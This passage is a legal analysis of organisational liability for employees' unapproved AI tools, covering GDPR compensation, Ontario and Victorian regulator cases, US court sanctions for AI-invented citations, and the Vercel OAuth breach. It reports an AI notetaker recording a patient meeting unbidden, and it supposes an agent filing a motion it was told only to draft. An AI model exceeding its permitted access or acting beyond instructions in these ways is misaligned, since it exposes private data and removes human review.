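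If the coordinator worked for a US hospital and the 3,000 records were patient records, the main dispute would be whether using a forbidden tool took her outside the scope of her job, as in the messenger's bicycle case. A nurse who looked up a neighbor's records out of curiosity would be more like the Stuttgart police officer, and the hospital would have a better defense.

The two systems differ most when the employer has been careful. Under Article 82, a company can avoid paying compensation by proving that no failure of its own caused the damage. Under the US regulation, the employee's violation counts as the hospital's even if the hospital took good precautions, although under other provisions the government considers the hospital's care and response when it decides on a penalty. The US rule also covers only penalties paid to the government, so a patient who wants compensation has to rely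 on some other law.

### The 3,000 records with only a written ban

If the company has only a handbook rule against unapproved AI tools, the coordinator could export the full customer list and connect outside software to her account without anyone noticing.

The ban would not protect the company from the customers' claims, because *juris* establishes that a company cannot avoid liability just by showing that an employee disobeyed an instruction. The company would have to prove that its security was appropriate, or that better security would not have stopped the transfer. Either would be difficult to prove if a simple limit on exports would have prevented the transfer.

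The company might still pay little, because each customer has to prove damage. A customer who only fears that someone may misuse his address would probably lose in Germany. A customer who paid €300 on a fraudulent invoice that used his order history has a clear loss, but he must show that the fraudster got the data from this leak. Customers who can show that they lost control of their data, for example because the service will not confirm that it has deleted the data, fall between these two cases. If all 3,000 customers proved damage of €50 each, the company would owe €150,000.

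The outside service creates a second problem, because Article 28 requires a company to have a written contract with any processor it uses. The Board treats the lack of one as an infringement for which both businesses are responsible. The terms the coordinator accepted may include the required clauses, but the company could hardly rely on those and still deny that the rest of the terms bind it. If the service used the records for its own purposes, such as training its models, it would become a controller for that use, but the company would still have to explain how the service got the records.

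A regulator could also fine the company if it proved intent or negligence. The managers' ignorance of the AI agent would be no defense. The Lithuanian judgment gives the company a better argument, since a written ban resembles an express objection made in advance. But the health center would have had to object to the release of a particular app, while the handbook contains only a general rule. The company also has authority over its employee that the health center did not have over an outside developer. The ban could even hurt the company, because it shows that it knew about the risk and did nothing to enforce its rule.

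### The same records with training and technical blocking

Suppose the company also trained its staff every year, blocked known AI services, limited exports to 50 records at a time and investigated alerts. Two months after attending the training, the coordinator exported the list in 60 batches over several days, sent them to her personal laptop in password-protected files, and let the AI agent work on them there.

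This company has a real chance of avoiding compensation. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, but does not require a company to prevent every leak. The company can produce training records, blocking rules and logs as evidence of its measures. Customers would ask why 60 exports in a few days did not raise an alert. If the exports did raise one that nobody read, the company would struggle to prove that its own failure had not caused the leak.

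The customers could also argue that the transfer itself breached Article 5 and that the company was responsible for the breach. If a court accepted this, the precautions would be irrelevant to compensation, and presumed fault would become nearly strict liability. The CJEU has described the regime as fault-based, which is a good reason to reject the argument, but a careful company can't yet be sure of winning.

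The precautions would also help against a fine. Regulators must consider the controller's degree of responsibility, including its technical and organizational measures, and can issue a reprimand instead of a fine for a minor infringement. The company would argue that it had not been negligent. The regulator might answer that the coordinator had acted intentionally and for the company's purposes, and it is uncertain whose fault counts. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 5 is €20 million or 4% of the whole corporate group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a breach of the security duties in Article 32 is half that.

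## Unapproved AI tools before privacy regulators: an Ontario hospital and an Australian department

The employee in *juris* disobeyed an instruction about marketing, and no AI was involved. Privacy regulators in Canada and Australia have since dealt with unapproved AI tools. In Ontario, an AI notetaker on its own recorded a hospital meeting that its user did not attend. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report. Neither case quite matches the purchasing coordinator's, because the man who had installed the notetaker no longer worked for the hospital, and ChatGPT only produced text for the child protection worker to use.

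### The notetaker at the hospital meeting

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) is a letter dated October 27, 2025, from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to an unnamed hospital. Its facts come from the hospital's own report. On September 23, 2024, the hospital's doctors discussed patients by name during online hepatology rounds. Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes and summarizes meetings, joined without notice and recorded the meeting. The hospital had never approved the tool. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 and installed Otter.ai on his personal device about 15 months later.

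Otter.ai got into the meeting through the physician's personal calendar, because of what the letter calls "two critical security gaps". While he worked at the hospital, he had used his personal email address for the meeting group, contrary to hospital policy. The meeting's organizer also failed to remove him from the invitation when he left. The link therefore stayed in his calendar, where Otter.ai found it. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the legal scholar Scassa describes Otter.ai as the physician's AI agent, which attended the rounds although he no longer did.

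The doctors learned of the recording only when Otter.ai emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the 65 people on the invitation list. The transcript covered seven patients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital cancelled the invitation, told staff to remove Otter.ai and similar tools from devices with access to hospital accounts, and asked everyone on the list to delete the email. Fifty-three people replied that they had deleted it or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so former colleagues other than the physician may also have still been getting invitations. The physician confirmed that he had removed all hospital material from his own accounts and devices. The hospital also told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond.

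On December 17, almost three months after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and wrote to the five patients who were still alive. It sent a copy of the letter to the estate trustee of one of the two who had died, and put a copy in the other's health record.

### What the commissioner's office recommended

The commissioner's office made eight recommendations. It thought the hospital, as custodian of the patients' information, should itself have asked Otter.ai to delete the data, and told it to do so. The office also said that in future breaches of this kind, the hospital's privacy office should contact the outside company immediately and directly, without relying on the account holder. The request matters because some vendors use recordings to train their systems. Scassa explains that Ontario's health-privacy law forbids this without the patient's express consent, even if names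 and ID numbers are removed.

Other recommendations dealt with how the tool got in. The office wanted an audit of what happens when staff leave, to make sure the hospital immediately cancels all their access, including calendar invitations. It also wanted every online meeting about patients to have a "lobby," where the host has to admit each participant manually.

These measures fit the incident better than some of the hospital's own. The hospital had set up a firewall to stop people on its premises from using Otter.ai, but this notetaker joined from outside with a valid link. The hospital had also rewritten its training, since the courses the physician took in 2021 and 2022 did not mention AI, but new training would not have reached him because he had already left. A lobby could have kept the notetaker out if the host noticed an unfamiliar participant and did not admit everyone.

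The letter, signed by an analyst in the commissioner's office, makes recommendations but imposes no penalty and contains no finding that the hospital broke the law. The office asked for a progress report by January 27, 2026, and said it might reopen the file if it learned more. In an earlier case that did not involve AI, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario formally found a hospital in breach of its duties on information practices and security, after a physician had accessed records without authorization. The office still decided against a formal review because of the steps the hospital had taken in response.

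Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) advises charities and other non-profits to take similar precautions. The advice is sensible, but the letter is evidence of what one regulator expects, not a rule for anyone else.

### A court report drafted with ChatGPT

The Australian case ended in a formal finding by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024, concerned an employee of the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing. Around September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child. The child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The court relies on such reports to decide whether a child needs protection and,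 in some cases, whether the child can stay at home.

The report said that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence of how well the parents supported the child's development. The worker's team manager had reviewed and approved the report. About a week after the department submitted it, one of the department's lawyers noticed the strange language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision about the child.

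The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this because its logs recorded who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed. OVIC found that the worker had probably entered names. Names appeared often in the passages that showed signs of ChatGPT, and removing them and putting them back would have taken time the worker was trying to save. Colleagues had also indicated that the worker typed in clients' names when demonstrating the tool to them.

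Between July and December 2023, nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13 percent of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website from work devices. When the chief information officer emailed them in April 2024 to ask what they used it for, ten replied. Some of the 900 may never have entered anything about a client, so the figure is not a count of privacy breaches.

More worryingly, senior staff who reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. They had to judge by the writing, looking for American spelling, nonsensical references or overly positive descriptions of parents, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from a caseworker's poor work. None of the other cases seemed to have affected the assessment of risk to a child as much as the first case did.

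### Why a general policy was not enough

The department pointed out that the worker had broken several provisions of its acceptable use of technology policy. The company in *juris* had unsuccessfully blamed an employee's disobedience, and the argument failed in Victoria too. OVIC asked what the department had done to prevent this kind of use.

When the worker wrote the report, the department had general online courses on privacy and security, a code of conduct and the technology policy. In May 2023 it had held three sessions on the risks of generative AI, but only for managers, who were supposed to discuss them with their teams. Ordinary staff had no training on generative AI and no rules about when they could use it, and the department did not restrict access to ChatGPT.

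OVIC found that the department had committed serious breaches of two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires an organization to take reasonable steps to keep the personal information it collects, uses or discloses accurate, complete and current. Principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect the information it holds from misuse, loss and unauthorized disclosure. What is reasonable depends on the context. Child protection files contain some of the most private information any government holds, and mistakes in them can hurt children. OVIC also thought the department should have known about the risks of ChatGPT by then.

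On October 25, 2023, the department issued specific guidance telling all staff not to put client or case information into public AI tools and not to use the tools for child protection queries. OVIC thought the content was mostly adequate, but that the department had weakened it by also telling staff to weigh the risks and benefits themselves. About 500 people came to each of two lunchtime talks on AI, which were largely about phishing and hackers. The department could block websites, but there was no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool.

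OVIC decided that guidance alone could not control the risk in child protection work, since the department had no way to see what its staff were typing. This view of written rules is unfavorable to the coordinator's employer, whose handbook contains only a ban on unapproved AI tools and is considerably less detailed than the department's guidance.

### The two-year ban

On September 3, 2024, OVIC served a compliance notice on the department. It required the department to:

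- direct child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools for their official duties;
- block 15 named tools for those staff, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly;
- scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block them too;
- prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software;
- tell OVIC how it had carried out each of these steps, and report every six months on how well they worked.

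The department had to start the blocking by November 5, 2024, and continue it until November 5, 2026. OVIC did not fine the department, but failing to comply with the notice would have been a criminal offense. The department accepted the findings and promised to make all reasonable efforts to comply. Its head called the case "an isolated incident", which is hard to reconcile with the 100 other suspect files.

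The department could ask OVIC to lift the blocks early if it had better controls or the technology had improved enough. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes the notice without mentioning any change, and OVIC's *News* page listed none by October 2026. So the blocking requirement appears to have run the full two years and ended on November 5. The notice sets no end date for the direction to staff, and it is unclear whether the department still blocks the tools.

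Child protection workers still may not paste case files into ChatGPT. In *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), last revised in June, OVIC tells every public body under the state's privacy law to keep personal information out of publicly available tools, such as the free versions of ChatGPT and Otter. It also asks organizations to notify it if anyone breaks the rule. Separate guidance covers tools that an organization buys for its own secure systems.

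### Controls instead of agency law

The duties to protect personal information belonged to the hospital and the department, so the regulators examined what those organizations had done to meet them. Neither regulator asked whether the person who installed or used the tool had authority to do so, or was acting within the scope of employment.

In the Ontario case, if Otter.ai was the physician's tool, its acts were his, and he had not worked for the hospital for over a year. The hospital would therefore have had an excellent defense to a claim based on vicarious liability. But it had left him on the invitation list for a meeting about patients, and the commissioner's office could criticize that whether or not he was still an employee.

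In Victoria, agency law played no part in the case, partly because of the principles OVIC chose to apply. OVIC noted that the worker's use of ChatGPT might also have breached other principles, such as the one that limits when an organization may disclose personal information, but it did not pursue them. Applying the disclosure principle would have required OVIC to treat the worker's act as the department's own, whereas the two principles it did apply require reasonable steps and so focus on the department's controls.

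OVIC's later guidance suggests it would have been willing to take that further step. In one of its examples, a hiring manager enters five candidates' CVs and interview notes into a public AI tool, and staff at the company that owns the tool review them. OVIC treats this as a breach of several principles without mentioning whether the employer had trained its staff or blocked such tools. An example in guidance has much less weight than a decision, and an employer with good controls would have reason to contest it.

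A regulator who followed either case in reviewing the coordinator's 3,000 customer records would focus on whether any employee could connect outside software to the customer list, and whether the company had reason to expect that someone would. The regulator would spend little time on her $5,000 limit or her job description. OVIC had to find that the department's steps were inadequate, whereas under the GDPR a company facing a compensation claim must prove its own defense.

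Neither case led to compensation for anyone. The mother, the father and a carer in the Victorian case described anxiety or feeling overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI, but OVIC's investigation was about the department's compliance. A person can bring a separate privacy complaint. OVIC's annual report describes one, not involving AI, in which a public body apologized and paid compensation for releasing documents without properly redacting them.

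### When nobody is at the keyboard

The worker typed information about the child into ChatGPT. The mistake about the doll reached the court because the worker used ChatGPT's text and a manager approved it. A person could have stopped at each of these points, and better training or a more careful manager might have helped.

Otter.ai recorded the hospital meeting although nobody had decided that it should. The physician presumably made only one choice, when he gave it access to his calendar, and he may have forgotten that the invitation was there. The doctors in the meeting didn't know they had anything to decide. This is why the Ontario recommendations put much weight on old invitations and on who can enter a meeting.

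The two cases call for different technical measures. A meeting lobby would not stop an employee from using ChatGPT in her browser, and blocking websites on the department's network would not have kept out a notetaker that joined from elsewhere. An employee-installed agent can cause both problems. The coordinator connected hers from inside the company, and it could keep using that access while she slept or after she changed jobs. If it runs on her own subscription, closing her email account may not cut off everything it can reach. A regulator who had read the Ontario letter would expect the company to look for such connections when she leaves and to write to the outside service itself about the 3,000 records.

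The notetaker was much easier to detect. The department had to search old case files for signs of ChatGPT and could not be sure what it had found. Otter.ai emailed the transcript to everyone on the list, which spread the patients' information but also revealed the breach. If it had sent the transcript only to the physician, the hospital might never have known. An AI agent that copies customer records to an outside service usually won't notify the company that it has done so.

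Half of the Victorian case was about accuracy, but the Ontario letter deals only with disclosure, probably because nobody is reported to have used the transcript to treat a patient. Scassa points out that general-purpose transcription tools may be worse at medical terms and drug names. If an unapproved notetaker's summary put the wrong drug in a patient's record, a regulator would have to consider accuracy too, and it might find that nobody had read the summary before it was filed.

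### Later decisions

The Ontario letter is the later of the two. In Victoria, OVIC's *Regulatory action* page lists no later investigation of an unapproved AI tool, and a change in OVIC's methods makes another one less likely. The commissioner, Sean Morrison, explained the change at a parliamentary hearing in February, transcribed in the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026). He told the committee that a full investigation can take six months or a year. OVIC now makes more use of preliminary inquiries, in which an agency in effect admits the problem and fixes it without a compliance notice.

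According to Baker McKenzie's *AI Scribes*, the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner published detailed advice in early 2026 on AI tools that take notes for health professionals. IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care* mentions a survey in which about a third of physicians wanted help to identify and vet AI products. Physicians have less reason to install their own notetaker if their hospital offers an approved one.

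If more cases end in private correspondence, people harmed by an unapproved AI agent will have few published findings to cite when arguing that an organization's controls were inadequate. Organizations will also have less guidance on how much they need to do beyond writing a ban.

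## A lawyer uses ChatGPT against firm policy: Johnson v. Dunn

US courts have also begun to consider how far an AI policy protects an organization. The cases involve law firms whose lawyers filed papers citing court decisions that an AI tool had invented. In February, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited a database that listed 239 US cases of AI "hallucination" by lawyers, and saw no sign that the problem was easing. In such a case, the judge may have to decide whether to punish the firm as well as the lawyer.

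The most encouraging case for an employer with a written AI policy is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow had used ChatGPT against the firm's rules, and Judge Anna Manasco punished him and two colleagues but not the firm. The case is only an analogy for employee-installed agents, because a person filed the text that ChatGPT produced, so Manasco did not rule on software acting alone.

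### Five false citations

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. The law firm Butler Snow defended Dunn, and in May 2025 it filed two motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. Johnson's lawyers reported that five of the citations in the motions were false. One was to a supposed 2021 decision refusing to delay a deposition, but the only case of that name they could find was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offense.

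William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to support two arguments and added the results without checking them. Cranford, who did not know Reeves had used ChatGPT, checked the additions for typos and grammar mistakes, then signed and filed the motions. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, led the practice group. He had skimmed the second motion and not read the first, but his name was on both.

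Butler Snow's policy on AI tools dated from June 2023, when its general counsel warned all its lawyers by email that AI output could look perfectly researched and still be wrong. A lawyer who wanted to use AI for research needed written permission from the practice group leader and had to check the results fully by traditional methods. Lunsford, who led the practice group, said nobody had ever asked him for permission. Reeves admitted that he knew of the policy and had not followed it.

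He had broken both parts of the policy, but only his failure to check the citations caused harm. If he had used ChatGPT without permission but looked up each case, the false citations would never have reached the court.

### The sanctions

Manasco gave all three lawyers the same punishment, although only Reeves had used ChatGPT. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and other licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She thought a fine would be too weak because, if fines worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite."

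The policy made things worse for Reeves, because ignoring so many warnings helped show that he had been extremely reckless. Cranford and Lunsford had not broken the rule on AI, but they had let motions go out under their names without checking the law in them. Two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions had not worked on them, and the judge released both.

She also released Butler Snow. The firm had a policy before the incident and a committee working on a fuller one. Afterwards it apologized, checked its lawyers' earlier filings and paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to do the same. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Butler Snow had told the court that it was "ultimately responsible for the acts of its attorneys" and had asked for no more than a modest sanction.

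The firm's controls had gaps. Its general counsel conceded that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The false citations got past Cranford because he did not normally check authorities his supervisors had added. Practice group leaders could also use AI without asking anyone. The retired judge Ralph Artigliere titled his commentary on the case *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), which is fair, since the policy did not keep the false citations out of court.

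### Why the usual rule did not apply

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally governs false statements of law in papers filed with a federal trial court. A lawyer who presents a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes that existing law supports the paper's arguments or that there is a good case for changing the law. He can break the rule without acting in bad faith.

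Rule 11(c)(1) (as reproduced by Justia) makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by its "partner, associate, or employee", except in "exceptional circumstances". This is close to vicarious liability, because the firm need not have done anything wrong itself. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1989) held that, under an earlier version of the rule, a judge could sanction the lawyer who signed a paper but not his firm. A 1993 amendment reversed that result.

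The same amendment excluded motions about discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and both of Butler Snow's motions were discovery motions. The drafters had expected the discovery rules to cover misconduct in them, but Manasco found nothing in those rules about false statements of law. She called the gap an apparently unintended anomaly. Alabama's ethics rule on honesty toward courts did not clearly apply either, because it forbids only knowing falsehoods.

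The judge's remaining option was her inherent power, which lets a court discipline the lawyers who appear before it even if no specific rule covers what they did. She could use it only if she found bad faith or something equivalent, and she considered each lawyer separately and then "the firm's own conduct". She found that Butler Snow had acted reasonably, so she had no basis for sanctioning the firm.

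The release therefore depended partly on the kind of motion Reeves had worked on. Manasco wrote that Cranford's conduct would otherwise have been "a textbook Rule 11 violation", and the firm would then have been jointly responsible unless the circumstances were exceptional. Butler Snow could have argued that its policy and its costly review met that standard. But many large firms now have AI policies, so having one is hardly exceptional. Manasco did not have to decide the point. Another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, did not have to decide it either in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026). Rule 11 did cover the brief in that case, which contained false quotations, but the lawyer practiced alone.

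The judge also did not explain why Lunsford's conduct was not the firm's. A firm can act only through people, and he was a partner who led the practice group and decided who could use ChatGPT. She considered his failure to check the motions equivalent to bad faith. The firm had distanced itself from his request to be excused from the hearing, which he made within hours of her order to explain the citations. It told her that it had not known of the request and that he should not have made it. Another judge might still treat a practice group leader's failings as the firm's own. Employers outside the legal profession would face the same argument if a senior manager ignored the company's AI policy.

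### Two firms that shared a bill

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the firms paid, rather than the individual lawyers. Jacqueline Lacey's lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. Nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

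Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, could not find two of the decisions and emailed the lawyers. The same day, K&L Gates sent a new version that removed those two citations but left in about half a dozen other errors. An associate thanked him for catching the mistakes but did not mention AI. Wilner learned that the lawyers had used it only after he ordered them to explain themselves.

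He found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", much the same standard that Manasco later applied to Butler Snow. He called the episode "a collective debacle" and ordered the two firms to pay a combined $31,100. He also threw out the briefs and denied Lacey the evidence she had asked for, so she too was penalized for her lawyers' mistake.

The cases differ most clearly in how the lawyers responded to the first warning. Three days after Manasco ordered an explanation, Butler Snow's lawyers admitted using ChatGPT, while Lacey's lawyers refiled a defective brief. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) cites an Oregon case as further evidence that a firm forthright with the court can sometimes avoid sanctions. Two firms also shared the fault in *Lacey*, and Wilner's order mentions no AI policy at either.

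The two judges also relied on different legal grounds. Wilner relied on Rule 11, a discovery rule and his inherent power, and did not discuss Rule 11's exception for discovery motions, which Manasco found decisive. Even if he had read Rule 11 as she did, he might still have made the firms pay, because he had found conduct equivalent to bad faith.

### A firm that paid despite its policy

A state judge in Chicago, Thomas Cushing, was harder on the firm Goldberg Segalla, which had defended the city's housing authority in a lead paint case. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*, he ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lawyer who had signed off on the motion to pay $10,000. He did not sanction the lawyer who had reportedly admitted using ChatGPT, whom the firm had fired. Cities 92.9 reported that the order was dated December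 5, 2025, and that the money was to go to the opposing law firm.

Sources disagree about Goldberg Segalla's AI policy. HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* states that the firm prohibited the use of AI at the time. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, which appears to describe the same case without naming the firm, reports that an earlier approval requirement had lapsed and that lawyers only had to review AI output meticulously. In both accounts, the lawyer broke the policy and the firm still had to pay. Federal Rule 11 does not bind a state court, so the case does not settle what counts as an exceptional circumstance under that rule. But it shows that a policy does not guarantee that a firm will avoid sanctions.

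### A policy the court never saw

A firm that relies on its policy also has to prove that it had one. In *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank*, decided in September 2026, the District of Columbia's highest local court found that four decisions cited in a brief did not exist. According to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*, the law firm told the judges that it barred employees from drafting legal documents with AI and covered the ban in annual training, but it did not attach the policy. It also did not say whether the two other lawyers listed on the brief had reviewed it.

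The court struck the whole brief and referred the matter to the office that disciplines lawyers, without finding misconduct. The firm had suggested only blacking out the false citations, but the judges called that "effectively no sanction at all". One of the judges, Stephen Glickman, wrote separately that the court probably could not use its inherent power to do more, because the firm and the lawyer appeared to have been negligent or grossly negligent but not to have acted in bad faith.

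A firm with an undocumented policy also escaped a financial penalty. This suggests that the bad-faith standard protected Butler Snow at least as much as its policy did, because carelessness alone would not have justified punishing Butler Snow.

### Why compensation is different

In *In re Jackson Hospital*, an Alabama bankruptcy case from November 2025, a lawyer at Gordon Rees, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, had filed papers with invented citations and then misled the judge about the use of AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025), Judge Christopher Hawkins reprimanded her and revoked her permission to practice in his court. The firm paid more than $50,000 in compensation, but he did not sanction it. It had adopted an AI policy in June 2023 and later added a rule on checking citations.

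But Gordon Rees had already paid its opponents $55,721.20, the full amount they had asked for. It had also conceded responsibility for its lawyers' conduct under the bankruptcy courts' counterpart to Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that the firm paid days before the hearing. Because the firm paid voluntarily, Hawkins did not have to decide whether it owed the money. He counted the payment in the firm's favor, which helped it avoid punishment.

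Those opponents spent the same time and money on the false citations whether or not Gordon Rees had a good policy. In *Lacey*, most of the $31,100 reimbursed State Farm for its payments toward Wilner's fees, and $5,000 went toward its legal costs of nearly $25,000. Johnson's lawyers discovered the false citations themselves. Manasco's order gave them nothing for that work, although she noted that one purpose of the inherent power is to make the innocent side whole.

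A company that owes compensation for an employee's act usually can't rely on its own good faith. Western Union had to pay even though its messenger had taken a forbidden bicycle, and under EU law juris could not escape liability just by showing that an employee had ignored instructions. Manasco's finding that Butler Snow had taken reasonable precautions would, by analogy, help the purchasing coordinator's employer against a claim that it had supervised her badly. It would not help much against vicarious liability for the lost order file.

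### If the software had filed the motion

Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford each had a chance to check the citations before the motions reached the court, and Manasco based the findings of bad faith on their failure to do so. An AI agent with access to Cranford's court login could have researched, written and filed a motion overnight, before any of them saw it.

A judge would then have to examine the earlier decision to give the software that access. Letting it file unread papers in a lawyer's name might well be reckless enough to count as bad faith. Bad faith would be harder to find if the lawyer had tested the software carefully and told it only to prepare drafts, but it filed one anyway. Under Rule 11, the judge would first have to decide whether a lawyer "presents" a paper that software files with his login. He probably does if he told it to file, but *Johnson* does not settle whether he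 does if he told it not to.

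## An employee grants an AI tool access to company systems: the Vercel breach and Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent needs access to an account before it can file a motion or place an order, and employees can often grant that access themselves in less than a minute. An employee did so at Vercel, a California company that hosts websites and apps for software developers. In April 2026, Vercel disclosed a breach that began with an AI tool the employee used. No court is known to have ruled on the consequences of the breach. The lawsuit *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a related problem, an AI agent that enters a website with its user's permission even though the website's owner has forbidden it.

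### The breach at Vercel

The tool was the AI Office Suite, which Context.ai released for consumers in June 2025. Its AI agents helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

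An attacker who had broken into Context.ai's systems appears to have used a stolen access token to enter the employee's Vercel work account on Google Workspace. From that account, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings an app needs to run and can include API keys and database passwords.

Vercel (2026) notified law enforcement and told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. It first identified "a limited subset" of affected customers, later found a small number of additional accounts, and closed the incident on October 16.

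Neither company's account suggests that the AI agents did anything wrong. The attacker used the access the employee had given the tool, so the breach is a direct example of what such access can lead to. It is unclear whether the employee broke a rule, because Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention whether anyone had approved the tool. Context.ai's statement that "Vercel is not a Context customer" suggests only that Vercel had not bought the tool.

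Vercel may have been warned later because an employee, rather than the company, signed up for the tool. Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March and informed one customer it knew was affected. By its own account, it learned about the stolen tokens only later, partly from information that Vercel provided. A company that buys an AI tool can insist on a contract that requires prompt notice of a breach, but an employee who signs up alone is unlikely to negotiate one.

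### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose the purchasing coordinator wants her AI agent to read her work email. When she connects it, Google shows her the permissions it would get, such as reading messages or editing files. If she clicks "Allow", Google gives the agent a token, a string of characters that the agent presents whenever it uses her account. This is called an OAuth grant. The agent never receives her password, but a thief who copies the token may be able to use her account too.

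The permissions she grants are called scopes, and they limit what the token can do. A tool that can read only her calendar is much less dangerous than one that can read every file she can open.

An employee can grant an AI tool access on her own because Google treats her as the user of the account, even though the account belongs to her employer. Her employer can prevent this, because Google lets a company's administrators control which outside apps can reach the company's data. Administrators can also write the message employees see when they try to install a forbidden app.

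Descriptions of Google Workspace's default setting for third-party apps conflict. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes a system that blocks unfamiliar apps until an administrator allows them. Harshawat writes in *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace* that employees can connect any app unless the company restricts access. Context.ai thought Vercel's settings had allowed the broad grant of access. Vercel traced the incident to the compromise of Context.ai and did not discuss its own settings.

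Microsoft had tightened its defaults before the breach. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) described a new policy that would stop employees from giving outside apps access to files and sites without an administrator's approval. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* announced the same requirement for email and Teams content, starting in late October 2025, for customers that use Microsoft's default policy.

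### Was the grant the company's act?

Context.ai might want to argue that the employee's grant of access was Vercel's own act, for instance to show that it had permission to enter Vercel's Workspace or that its terms bound Vercel. The ordinary rules on authority would apply, as they do when an employee clicks "I agree" on a website.

To show apparent authority, Context.ai would have to point to something Vercel did. The employee's work account is weak evidence, like the email address in the railcar case. The settings are somewhat stronger evidence, since Vercel controlled them and they apparently allowed the grant. But the fact that a system allows something does not show that the company approves of it. If an employee with a warehouse key lets a stranger in at midnight, the stranger should not assume that the owner agreed.

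Context.ai had also aimed the product at consumers, so it had reason to think people were signing up on their own behalf. And it announced that Vercel was not a customer, which would make it awkward to argue that Vercel had accepted its terms.

Context.ai could also argue that the employee had implied authority. If a company has let its staff connect scheduling tools and note-taking apps for years without objecting, an employee could reasonably believe she may connect another. That belief is less reasonable when she grants "Allow All" permissions, because permission to connect a calendar app does not imply permission to give an outside company access to everything in the account.

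How the settings came about would also matter. If nobody in the IT department looked at them, they are very weak evidence of what the company wanted. A company that switched off a protective default like Microsoft's made a deliberate choice, and employees who knew of it could more reasonably treat it as permission, unless they also knew of a ban on such tools.

### What Vercel's customers would have to prove

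A customer whose keys were stolen did not rely on anyone's authority to grant the AI tool access. Its claim would be about carelessness or its contract with Vercel. No such lawsuit has come to light. Ten days after the disclosure, Strauss Borrelli, a law firm that specializes in data breaches, announced that it was looking into the matter (*Vercel Cybersecurity Incident Investigation*, 2026). The firm might bring claims like those in its complaint against a different company, *Castaneda v. Chime Financial, Inc* (2026), which includes negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment.

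A customer's negligence claim could start with the employee, who gave a consumer tool very broad permissions. If the employee wanted the tool for work, Vercel might be vicariously liable for that carelessness. The customer could also blame Vercel directly for letting one employee grant such access, or for letting one employee's account give access to customers' credentials. The direct claim looks stronger. Many careful people click "Allow" without much thought, but a company that stores other businesses' passwords should expect this and limit what a thief can reach from one stolen account.

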